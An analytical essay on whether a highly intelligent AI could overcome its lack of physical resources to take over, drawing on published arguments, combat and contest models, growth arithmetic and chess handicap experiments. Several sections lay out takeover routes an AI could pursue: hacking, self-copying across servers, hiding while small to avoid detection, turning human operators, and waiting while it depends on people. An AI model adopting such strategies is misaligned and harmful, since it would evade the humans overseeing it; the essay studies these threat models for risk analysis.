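# Intelligence, Physical Resources and the Risk of AI Takeover

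## The two arguments and what they disagree about

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer reverse it. People have long disagreed about whether a very intelligent AI could bring one about, and much of the dispute is about physical resources. Software has no body, and humans own the weapons, factories, power stations and data centers that any AI runs on or would need in a fight. Some people conclude that an AI, however intelligent, would lose any fight it started. Others reply that an AI with a network connection could overcome its initial lack of resources by acquiring money, computers, human helpers and machines.

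Both arguments start from obvious facts: a tank beats an unarmed genius, and people send money to strangers on the internet. They disagree about how much skill it takes to make up for a given lack of physical resources, and how quickly skill can be used to get those resources.

### The resource argument

The resource argument holds that whoever has far more physical resources will beat a cleverer opponent who has few. For example, a fool in a tank will beat an unarmed genius in an open field. The genius may understand ballistics, know where the armour is thin and guess the driver's next turn, but every plan that would stop the tank needs some object the genius doesn't have. Humans hold nearly all the physical resources and can also cut the electricity to the data centre. This leaves the AI worse off than the genius, who doesn't depend on the opponent for survival.

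The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes one of the better versions of the argument in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. Lee accepts that AI may well surpass human intelligence, but he thinks the step from intelligence to power is weak, because a rogue AI would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations that want to keep what they have. He points to the Second World War, which Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped to win with their ideas. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge, since only a government could mobilise the resources needed to enrich uranium or intercept German messages. The example shows that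 the ideas were not enough by themselves, but it shows less about what a genius bent on power could do, because none of these scientists was trying to seize power.

Lee also argues that gaining knowledge takes resources, a point missing from versions of the argument that consider only who has the weapons. He holds that living organisms, battles and elections are too complex for anyone to predict by thought alone, so a planner eventually has to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. If he is right, an AI without a laboratory would lack the means to build a new weapon and might not even be able to find out which design works.

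The obvious way for an AI to get around these limits is to have people act for it, and Adam Elkus criticises that idea in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). An AI without a body depends on others for every physical act, and people lie, make mistakes and look after their own interests. Elkus borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the way the world interferes with plans, and he complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans face it. His main example is Vladimir Putin, who prepared the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle and heard what he wanted to hear from informants, spies and officers. The example is odd because Putin had an army and a treasury and failed largely through bad judgement, which suggests that judgement matters. Elkus's point about dependence still holds, though he does not claim that it refutes the takeover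 scenarios outright.

### The access argument

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online resources for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet need not stay confined to its owner's servers. It can pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask them for help, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. With internet access, it can do whatever a remote employee or a hacker can do. It could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their operators, and they suspect that companies might themselves put AIs in charge of whole fleets of robots. The longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be to take over. It might not even need robots if a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory were enough.

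Yudkowsky and Soares mention a few small precedents for some of this. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded it back. Text from another language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Neither system was trying to recruit anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a capable system could do on purpose. The question is fair, but the favours in these cases were small. Complaining to a company or walking to a parade takes an evening at most, while a takeover would require some people to do things that are illegal, dangerous or plainly against their own interests.

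AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, makes the same reply in *AI can win a conflict against us*, with an explicit condition on capability. A weak AI might just obey, and one roughly on a level with humanity might bargain. Only a sufficiently capable one would have reason to try for control. The article then lists what such an AI could do:

- build wealth, as the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin did without anyone needing to know that he, she or it was human
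- persuade people, by payment, deception, argument, intimidation or charm
- break into computer systems
- copy itself onto other machines
- develop new technologies, including weapons
- combine all of these in one plan
- do things that no human has thought of

The reasoning behind the list is that the world offers so many possible strategies that a better searcher should find winning ones its opponents overlook. The last item on the list is defined in a way that makes it impossible to check. People already do all the others, but the article doesn't estimate how much an AI could get by each route, or how soon.

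Yudkowsky's older essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, goes deeper by attacking the contrast between brains and material itself. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he writes, "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans began without guns, metal or money and invented all of them, so the tank that beats the genius is itself a product of intelligence. This is right, and it refutes any claim that thinking can never produce material power. But it doesn't show that thinking can do so quickly. Getting from bare hands to tanks took many thousands of years and the cooperation of a great many people, and an AI in a conflict with humans would face opponents who could notice what it was doing.

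### What "intelligence" has to mean

Some of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked to define it and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same reasoning, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

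The broad definition produces a few silly rankings, but its more serious problem is that it makes the resource argument false by definition. If "more intelligent" means "better at getting what it wants, whatever stands in the way", then a superintelligent AI gets what it wants with or without tanks, and we learn nothing about how much tanks matter.

Patel then considers a narrow definition of intelligence, roughly skill with abstract concepts and rotating shapes. Anyone using this definition has to show that intelligence leads to power, and Patel doubts that the link is strong. He guesses, without giving figures, that extreme power might correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government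 legitimate. Patel does expect intelligence to matter for groups, because Britain built an empire partly by having many inventors like Richard Trevithick, who built the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. So he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone through ordinary commerce, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting the world.

Patel's readers made two good replies. A commenter on his essay wrote that intelligence can still be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and that it is hard to imagine a president with an IQ of 70. Someone replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum added that the physicist's talent and the politician's usually belong to different people, whereas one AI could have both and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That would blur Patel's distinction between the clever individual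 and the successful group.

Magnus Vinding objected to this use of the word "intelligence" before Patel's essay. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that writers on superintelligence shift its meaning from "cognitive abilities" to "the ability to achieve goals in general", and that this shift is very misleading.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the narrow meaning of intelligence. They explain in *Isn't intelligence overrated?* that they mean what separates humans from mice, including charisma, which comes from the brain just as algebra does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. This broader meaning answers the objection that nerds don't run the world, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about the tank.

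Predictions can be scored by the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. A forecaster who gave 80% to the actual outcome scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, and one who gave it 20% scores about −1.61, regardless of their wealth or power. Steering is harder to score fairly, because the outcome depends partly on the steerer's resources. The authors' example of a skilled steerer is the chess program Stockfish, but chess avoids this problem because both players normally begin with the same pieces.

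The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that loses its legs. The agent can then achieve fewer goals, but it would be strange to call it less intelligent. Its competence has fallen, because competence depends on body and tools as well as on thought.

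The remedy is to define intelligence and resources separately. From here on, *intelligence* means the ability to work out which actions will achieve a goal, excluding the means to carry them out. Those means are *resources*, which include weapons, machines, energy, computing hardware, money and people who do what the agent asks. Knowing what to say to a crowd is part of intelligence, but a crowd that already obeys is a resource. *Power* is the ability to get what one wants even when others resist, and it depends on both intelligence and resources. By these definitions, Stalin had enormous resources and an unknown level of intelligence, and an AI could be superintelligent but powerless. Whether it would stay powerless is an empirical question.

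### Three questions about one tank

With the terms apart, it becomes easier to see that people in this debate are often answering different questions.

If neither side can add to what it has, whether the genius can beat the tank depends on how large the gaps in skill and material are. Lee adds that humans can ask other AI systems for advice, so the gap that matters is between the best AI and humans helped by the second-best. Yudkowsky and Soares treat being able to win from a worse starting position as part of what being smarter means, at least in chess, but that doesn't establish how much worse the position can be.

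If resources can change hands, a genius without a tank might be able to get one. The argument then depends on how fast intelligence can be turned into resources by earning, persuading, stealing, inventing or building, a process we can call *conversion*. MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked for ways to get from an internet-connected computer to "controlling substantial physical resources". *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* finds it plausible that a smart enough AI could do this, but doubts that any individual in history has made so drastic a gain so fast. The speed of conversion matters relative to how quickly opponents react. A genius who needs a year to acquire a tank is harmless if its owners notice the plan within a week, but may be unstoppable if they take two years to notice.

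The fool in the tank is usually under orders, so whoever the crew obeys controls the tank in practice. An AI could win crews over. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes this route, in which an AI with few resources of its own steers human institutions. Or the AI could have the tank already. People may give an AI system *delegated control*, meaning control over resources that they hand over deliberately, because it runs a warehouse or a power grid more cheaply than they do. In that case the picture of the unarmed genius is wrong, because the AI already controls physical resources at the start.

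The resource argument is strongest when each side's resources are fixed. To rule out a takeover, it also requires that turning intelligence into resources be slow or easy to interrupt, and that the crews who operate the weapons stay loyal. Someone can accept that a tank always beats a genius and still expect a takeover because they think the genius will gain control of the tank.

### Could an AI do it, as opposed to would it

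Both arguments concern whether an AI takeover attempt could succeed. They leave aside the separate dispute about whether an AI would have goals that lead it to attempt one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats the ability to take control from humans as a separate premise, which could hold because AI systems act quickly and destructively or because they gather resources gradually. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, likewise sets aside why AIs might want to overthrow humanity and asks what would happen if they tried. AISafety.info claims only that AIs could defeat humans if they chose to.

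Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, takes up the other dispute. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), he argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions and would do nothing without input, however intelligent they became. Even if he is right, a malicious person could tell an AI to wipe out humanity, as he himself notes, and the outcome would then depend on whether the AI could do it.

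The two disputes overlap when an argument about an AI's motives rests on a claim about resources. *Memetic Judo #2* reports a common argument of this kind, that an AI would not turn on humans while it needed them to maintain its servers and power supply. If the AI does need humans for this, it has a reason to wait and a reason to acquire its own power supply in the meantime.

The evidence on the three questions varies widely in quality. Formal models can show what follows from assumptions about skill, numbers and growth. Handicap games can measure how much material a given advantage in skill can offset, but only within the game. Wars and studies of people and institutions include the effects of friction and loyalty, but cover only the human range of intelligence. Tests of AI systems and the incidents of 2026 show what existing systems can obtain, and physical infrastructure shows what they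 would still need people for. Takeover scenarios are useful mainly for exposing assumptions, and expert estimates for showing how much informed people think those assumptions matter.

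## What formal models say about skill, numbers and growth

Military theorists and economists worked out formulas for the trade-off between skill and numbers long before many people worried about AI. The size of an AI's advantage in skill has to be estimated separately, but a formula can then show how much material that advantage could offset. Each result depends mostly on one assumption.

### Lanchester's laws of combat

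The best-known formulas come from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who wrote about air power at the start of the First World War. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), he considered a battle in which both sides have firearms and can aim at individual enemies. Suppose Blue has B soldiers who each disable b enemies an hour, and Red has R soldiers who each disable r. Each side loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

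$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. Blue wins a fight to the finish if this quantity is positive, and Red wins if it is negative. The strength of a force is therefore its effectiveness per soldier times the *square* of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law. A force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs soldiers 9 times as effective to draw, and one outnumbered 1,000 to 1 needs soldiers a million times as effective.

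Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also gives the enemy more targets to spread its fire over. Lanchester calculated that it would take 250 machine-gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, even if each gunner did as much damage as 16 riflemen in the same time. About 63 would be enough if gunners lasted as long as riflemen. But the enemy concentrates on each of the 250 gunners the fire it would otherwise spread over four riflemen, so each gunner lasts only a quarter as long and does the work of four riflemen rather than 16.

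The result changes if the soldiers can't pick out individual targets and instead fire into the area where they know the enemy is. A small force is then harder to hit because there are fewer people in the area. Each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, and bB − rR stays constant. Under this linear law, a force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs only 3 times the effectiveness. Lanchester thought ancient hand-to-hand fighting worked in much the same way, since one man could usually fight only one other.

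The same two forces can fight under either law, depending on the range. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, the gunners count as 1,600 riflemen and win. If the riflemen get close enough to aim at individual gunners, they win even after losing half their men on the way, because their strength is then 600², or 360,000, while the gunners' is 16 × 100², or 160,000.

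So the result depends on whether the larger side can find its opponents and use all its weapons against them. Lanchester said his conclusion that small forces are helpless did not apply to a force that was concealed or "dug in". *Ant warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) describes a test of this idea. In the video game Age of Empires II, a small army of strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, but where water funnelled the attackers, nine knights could kill up to 70. The researchers then put 20 large meat ants against as many as 200 small Argentine ants, and fewer meat ants died when wooden strips broke up the floor of the arena.

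An AI running in one data centre at a known address is like the knights on open ground. Copies spread across rented and stolen servers would be more like the dug-in force, at least until someone found them.

A clever commander can also overcome a larger force by fighting it one part at a time. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the example of a force with half as many units as its enemy, each three times as effective. It loses under the square law, since 3 is less than 2². But if it can fight the enemy in two equal halves, one after the other, it destroys both and has nearly 60% of its own units left. In general, fighting an enemy in N equal parts, one at a time, divides the enemy's strength by N. A force outnumbered 3 to 1 that could fight its enemy a third at a time would need only 3 times the effectiveness, instead of 9.

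MacKay adds that the square law may not apply early in a battle between a few greatly superior units and a crowd of weaker ones. The superior units find targets everywhere, while most of the crowd can't engage them. The superior units may still lose later, once the crowd has thinned out.

It is unclear how intelligence would enter Lanchester's "effectiveness" at all, which matters for the resource argument. He had weapons in mind, and wrote that training and morale could no more go into an equation than the quality of wine could be judged by weight. The machine-gunner's sixteenfold advantage comes from the gun, which is a resource. Intelligence is more likely to help in choosing where, when and against which part of the enemy to fight, since better thinking wouldn't make a rifle fire 16 times as fast.

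Both laws are also rough guides at best. MacKay reports that they fit records of real battles poorly, and Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat does not follow the square law.

### The chance of winning a contest

In Lanchester's equations, the stronger side always wins, however narrow its lead. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds randomness to the model. The weaker side can then win only if the two sides become roughly equal at some point during the battle, after which each has about an even chance of winning. The weaker side's chance of winning is therefore about half the chance that the sides ever become equal, and it is tiny when the starting gap is large.

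Economists use a simpler formula that covers lawsuits, elections and lobbying as well as battles. A *contest success function* gives each side's chance of winning from what each side puts in. In the standard version, due to Gordon Tullock, the inputs enter as a ratio. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that one can multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for how effective they are. With q for quality, R for resources and primes for the opponent, the chance of winning is

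$$p = \frac{(qR)^m}{(qR)^m + (q'R')^m}$$

The exponent m measures how strongly the odds favor the side with the larger total. Suppose an AI has 1/1000 of its opponent's resources and uses them 100 times as well. Its total is then a tenth of the opponent's, and its probability of winning is about 24% at m = 0.5, 9% at m = 1 and 1% at m = 2. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's deterministic battles are the limiting case in which m goes to infinity.

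Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe a derivation in which a lower m means more noise. Each side's performance is its capacity multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. When m is close to zero, the contest is a lottery, and when m is very high, the side with more capacity almost always wins. A side with few resources should therefore look for noisy contests. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding".

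The result also depends on where the formula puts the advantage in quality. Jia and Skaperdas give a version with it outside the exponent, so that the AI's side counts as 100 × R^m. At m = 1 this makes no difference. At m = 2, where this version has the same shape as the square law, the change lowers the AI's chance of winning from 1% to about 0.01%. At m = 0.5 it raises the chance from 24% to 76%. Two people could therefore agree about the AI's skill, its resources and the exponent and still disagree about who would probably win. Jia and Skaperdas say that very little research has estimated such functions for warfare, so nobody can settle the disagreement by looking up m.

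A low chance of winning is less reassuring if the AI can try repeatedly. A 1% chance taken 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent and failure has no consequences. These conditions may nearly hold for guessing a password, but they plainly don't for seizing a military base, because the defenders would respond to the first attempt.

The resources in the formula are those that each side *commits* to the contest, which may be much less than it owns. Hirshleifer shows how large the difference can be with another version, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

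$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(C_2 - C_1)}}$$

Here C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' efforts, and k sets how much a given difference between them matters. In his example, k is 0.04, and one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units. The second does best by committing nothing, which leaves it with a 6.7% chance of winning the prize, or a 6.7% share of it. Under the ratio formula, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose, so both sides always commit something.

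Hirshleifer thinks the difference formula suits conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and victors who get tired or distracted. Those conditions seem at least as likely in a conflict with software as in a war between armies. His example also suggests a weakness in the resource argument, because humanity's total wealth would matter little in a contest that most people hadn't noticed or didn't think important. However, a government that did notice could commit much more.

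### When thinking has to wait for experiments

Contests are about beating an opponent, but an AI trying to gain power would also have to produce things, such as money, software, machines or a weapon that works. For this economists have a formula that shows how well one input can replace another. If I is the amount of thinking, K is the amount of physical input (laboratories, materials, machines) and both have equal weight, output is

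$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} I^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The number σ is the *elasticity of substitution*. A low value means that the inputs need each other, like a cook and a kitchen. A high value means that more of one can stand in for a lack of the other. Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1, then increase only the thinking:

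| Elasticity σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited intelligence at most doubles output. Further growth requires more physical input, so a highly intelligent agent with ten times the laboratory would produce more than one with unlimited intelligence and the original laboratory. Above 1, there is no ceiling, and intelligence can produce some output even with no physical input. At 0.9 there is a ceiling, but it is 512 times the starting output, so it would do little to keep an AI weak.

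Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. He argues that it can't, because progress also takes experiments, which happen in the physical world at their own speed. Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, makes a similar argument in a 2025 paper on the "illusion" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), stressing that an AI would depend on physical materials and machines. In the formula's terms, both men think σ is well below 1 for the things an AI would need to take over. This is also the best way to read Timothy B. Lee's point that living organisms and battles are too complex to predict by thought alone.

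They are surely right about some tasks. A chemist can't work out the exact yield of an untried reaction by reasoning alone, and a drug trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. But the argument has several gaps.

The elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical resources probably varies from task to task. Finding a flaw in a program takes a copy of the program and some computing time, whereas building a better jet engine takes a test rig. An AI could favour routes to power on which thinking easily replaces material. An argument that limited physical resources rule out a takeover would have to hold for all of those routes, or at least for some step they all share.

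Intelligence may also make the physical input more productive. If a better scientist learns as much from one experiment as others learn from ten, one laboratory does the work of ten, and with σ at 0.5 the ceiling rises from 2 to 20. The formula treats thinking and experiments as separate inputs, but part of a scientist's skill is choosing experiments. No one knows how much waste a superhuman scientist could remove, but there is a limit, because some experiments are already about as informative as they can be.

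The ceiling K need not stay fixed either. An AI with money could raise it by paying for laboratory time, though not immediately. An AI with delegated control of a laboratory would have that time from the start.

Finally, the AI might not have to discover anything. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail* accepts, for the sake of argument, the pessimists' view that an AI can't develop advanced nanotechnology, make any radically empowering scientific discovery, improve itself very far or manipulate people better than the best human con artist. It argues that an AI with a harmful goal, speed, a vast memory and superior planning would still pose plenty of danger, using weapons familiar to engineers.

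Nintil also helps the other side by conceding that a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing interesting, and that one sent to seventeenth-century London would face severe limits. On this account, an AI today is dangerous because computers can be rented fairly anonymously and people deal with one another through screens. Kelly and Mueller could accept all of this. The AI in Nintil's essay gets its physical input from the surrounding society, so their objection depends on how much that society would let it have.

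### Catching up by doubling

A small side that grows faster than a large one eventually overtakes it. If it starts with a millionth of its rival's resources, it needs about 20 relative doublings to draw level, because 2²⁰ is about a million. "Relative" means that the rival's own growth comes off the total. For a small side that doubles every d years and a rival that doubles every D years, the time to catch up from a gap of G is

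$$T = \frac{\log_2 G}{1/d - 1/D}$$

A challenger that starts with less capital than its rival can catch up only by growing faster. If the rival's capital doubles every ten years (about 7% growth a year), a challenger that starts with a millionth as much and doubles every year catches up in 22 years. Doubling every six months shortens that to a little over ten years, and doubling every month shortens it to about 20 months. A challenger that doubles every year but starts with a thousandth as much catches up in 11 years, so starting with a thousand times more capital saves about as much time as doubling twice as fast.

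This is the strongest formal point for the access argument. It also shows that someone making the resource argument would have to claim that the doubling time is long. A program can copy itself in minutes if it finds free computers, but factories can double only as fast as they can build and equip new ones.

This result depends on the assumption that the doubling continues twenty times in a row, from a millionth to parity. Growth usually slows. A thief who doubles his takings every month soon runs out of unguarded accounts, and a company that doubles its sales every year eventually runs out of customers. The formula gives no reason to think that an AI would keep doubling all the way to parity.

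Skill reduces how much an AI must grow, but by less than one might expect. If the advantage is inside the exponent, the AI in the earlier example, which uses resources 100 times as well as its opponent, has an even chance in a contest once it holds a hundredth of the opponent's resources. Starting from a millionth, its resources must double about 13 times relative to the opponent's, rather than the 20 times needed without the advantage. The hundredfold advantage therefore saves fewer than 7 doublings.

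The same example shows how suddenly the balance could change. With m = 2, the AI has about a 1% chance of winning after 10 doublings, when it holds a thousandth of its rival's resources. After 15 doublings, it holds about 3% and its chance is over 90%. Humans would still own nearly everything, so someone who looked only at their share would miss the danger. The shift takes five years if the AI's resources double every year, or five months if they double every month. These figures come from made-up inputs, but any similar combination of skill and fast growth gives a short period in which the likely winner changes.

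### An AI that has to pay for power

In the doubling calculation, resources simply grow. Gans (2018), an economist at the University of Toronto, asks in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* whether an AI would find it worthwhile to take resources from others, and whether it would risk doing so. His model concerns the "paperclip apocalypse", Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to make them.

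Gans starts from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's "jungle" economy, in which each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than all humans and always has a use for more resources therefore ends up with everything. As Gans notes, this assumes the AI's power rather than explaining it. When it is first switched on, the AI may be good at making paperclips but unable to take anything.

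He therefore makes power an investment. Reaching strength y costs the AI c(y) and lets it take the resources of everyone below that level. If f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, the AI chooses y to maximise

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

The AI keeps taking property as long as the next person's property is worth more than the extra power needed to take it. If this holds for every person, it takes everything. Suppose everyone has equal property, adding up to 1, and the power to take a share y of it costs 0.4y². Even the last of the property costs only 0.8 per unit to take, so the AI takes everything, spending 0.4 on power and keeping 0.6. If the cost is y² instead, the AI stops at half, because beyond that point each unit of property costs more to take than it is worth.

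The AI can also use only the resources it has already taken for each step, and since it starts with nothing, the first step must require none. Gans remarks that philosophers usually assume the AI gets its first resources through persuasion or trade. He assumes that the resources required rise smoothly after that, so there is always a next victim the AI has enough resources to overpower. A large jump, say between robbing companies and defeating an army, could stop it partway. Gans also assumes that humans can't form coalitions, which makes the AI's task far easier than it would be against a government.

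Gans's most surprising result is that the AI may choose not to gain power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs with goals of their own, and that it can gain power only by switching on one that specialises in doing so. The paperclip AI then faces the same problem that humans faced when they switched it on. The new AI would be stronger, have a different goal and be able to use the paperclip AI's resources. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the power-seeking AI off. It would still switch on research AIs, since they have no power to take anything, and would obtain its resources through voluntary trade. Gans concludes that humans would be no worse off.

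The argument is neat, and it rightly treats control as a problem for AIs as well as for people, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Gans says it depends entirely on whether an improved AI is a different agent. He accepts that if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal, the risk of a paperclip apocalypse returns, and he leaves open whether it can. An AI might also hand the work to copies of itself that share its goal, which would remove the conflict of interest. His conclusion about humans assumes that resources gained by trade never turn into power, but in practice money buys weapons and guards. The argument also requires the AI to be more careful than the people who built it, since they switched on something they couldn't control.

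### Secrecy, defection and new weapons

These models all assume that both sides know roughly what they are fighting over and that no one changes sides. An AI would have good reasons to make both assumptions false.

Secrecy matters most when the AI is small. An AI that is still 15 doublings from parity would lose almost any open fight, so it has to hide or be useful enough that nobody wants to stop it. The growth formula does not include the risk of discovery. If the chance of detection were 10% in each doubling period, and detection meant defeat, the AI would get through 20 periods only 12% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would succeed 82% of the time. The odds would be worse if larger operations are harder to hide, and better if the AI becomes strong enough to survive being found.

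Defection is more powerful than any advantage in skill that the combat models allow for, because when a soldier changes sides, one army shrinks and the other grows. Under the square law, a force of 100 needs 9 times the effectiveness to match a force of 300, but if 100 of the 300 switch sides, the two armies are equal without any advantage in skill. Even at odds of 1,000 to 1, the sides become equal if just under half of the larger force switches. That is a lot of people to persuade, though a few who control the right passwords or the chain of command might bring many others with them. Gans rules out alliances, so his model can't describe this route either.

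Lanchester's constants b and r stay the same throughout a battle, and even a machine gun only makes one of them larger. Neither the square law nor the linear law describes a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen or a computer worm, because the damage it does hardly depends on how many soldiers or machines its maker has. An AI would still have to find such a weapon, make it and get it past any defences, and the elasticity of substitution for that task could be very low.

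## Games in which the stronger player starts with less

Chess can be used to measure how much material a given lead in skill can offset, because players have ratings and anyone can count the pieces. This is the number that matters most, and the formulas for combat and contests don't supply it. When two players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can start without some pieces, a handicap known as *material odds*. At queen odds the stronger player starts without a queen, and at knight odds without one knight. Masters of the 18th and 19th centuries gave odds to tempt amateurs into playing for money, and people graded amateurs by the handicap they needed, calling one a "rook player" and another a "pawn and move player".

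Players now use the *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player 200 points ahead should score 76%, one 400 points ahead 91%, and one 800 points ahead 99%. This is Tullock's ratio formula with an exponent of 1 and 10^(R/400) as each side's total, where R is the player's rating, so every 400 points multiplies a player's effective strength by ten. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, an international master is usually rated around 2400 and a grandmaster around 2500 or higher. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, is rated about 2850.

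### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss how the fight would go, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal replied that the outcome depends on how many pieces the superior opponent has, and ran an experiment to test this.

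titotal's online results suggested a FIDE rating of about 1100. The chess program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, so the formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million in an even game, and the true chance is probably lower. titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at full strength:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | What happened | Games titotal won |
|---|---|---|
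| Queen | 1 loss in 10 games | about 90% |
| Two bishops | losses and wins alternated | about 50% |
| Rook | about 20 games before the first draw, 30 more before the first win | about 2% |
| Knight | lost every game | none |

The winning method at queen odds was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops had been exchanged, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

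The rook result is more surprising, since a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. But a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time the extra rook could move freely, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The resource argument has a similar weakness, because tanks matter little in a conflict that ends before anyone deploys them.

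titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For chess this is certainly true, since a lone king can't checkmate anyone. The experiment therefore refutes Miles's claim as a general rule. It is much less reliable as a guide to how big the imbalance has to be, because Stockfish is a poor choice of opponent for this purpose.

### Engines built to play with less

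Stockfish chooses its moves by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. This works well from an equal position, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against best play. The assumption then gives it little help in choosing the move that a weak player is most likely to answer badly, whereas a human master would set traps.

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random, with equal probability, can't be exploited. But against someone who always plays rock, the random player wins only a third of the time, while a player who noticed the habit would win every time by playing paper.

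Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine based on a neural network, to exploit human error in this way. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote the engine Komodo, runs these bots on his home computers and reports most of their results. The bots complicate the game and avoid exchanges. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, so the side with less should keep pieces on the board. titotal, who started with more, won by applying the same arithmetic and exchanging pieces.

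Matches at odds show this effect. Komodo beat strong grandmasters in 2015 when it gave up a pawn, or a rook for a knight, and in 2016 it beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, 2½–1½ at similarly small handicaps. At knight odds, however, Komodo lost 5–1 to David Smerdon in 2020, and its successor, Komodo Dragon, lost to three other grandmasters over the next two years. The first Leela bot for knight odds also lost, 7–3 to David Navara in March 2024, but by December an upgraded version with a specialised network had beaten the grandmaster Awonder Liang with six wins, seven draws and one loss.

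A forum user, M ANSARI, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, found ordinary Stockfish quite easy to beat at queen odds and the Leela bot extremely hard in one-minute games. Kaufman answered in the same discussion, in April 2025, that players from the world's top 50 had by then played about 180 blitz games at knight odds. They had drawn about 15% and won none. (In blitz, each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game, plus two or three seconds a move.)

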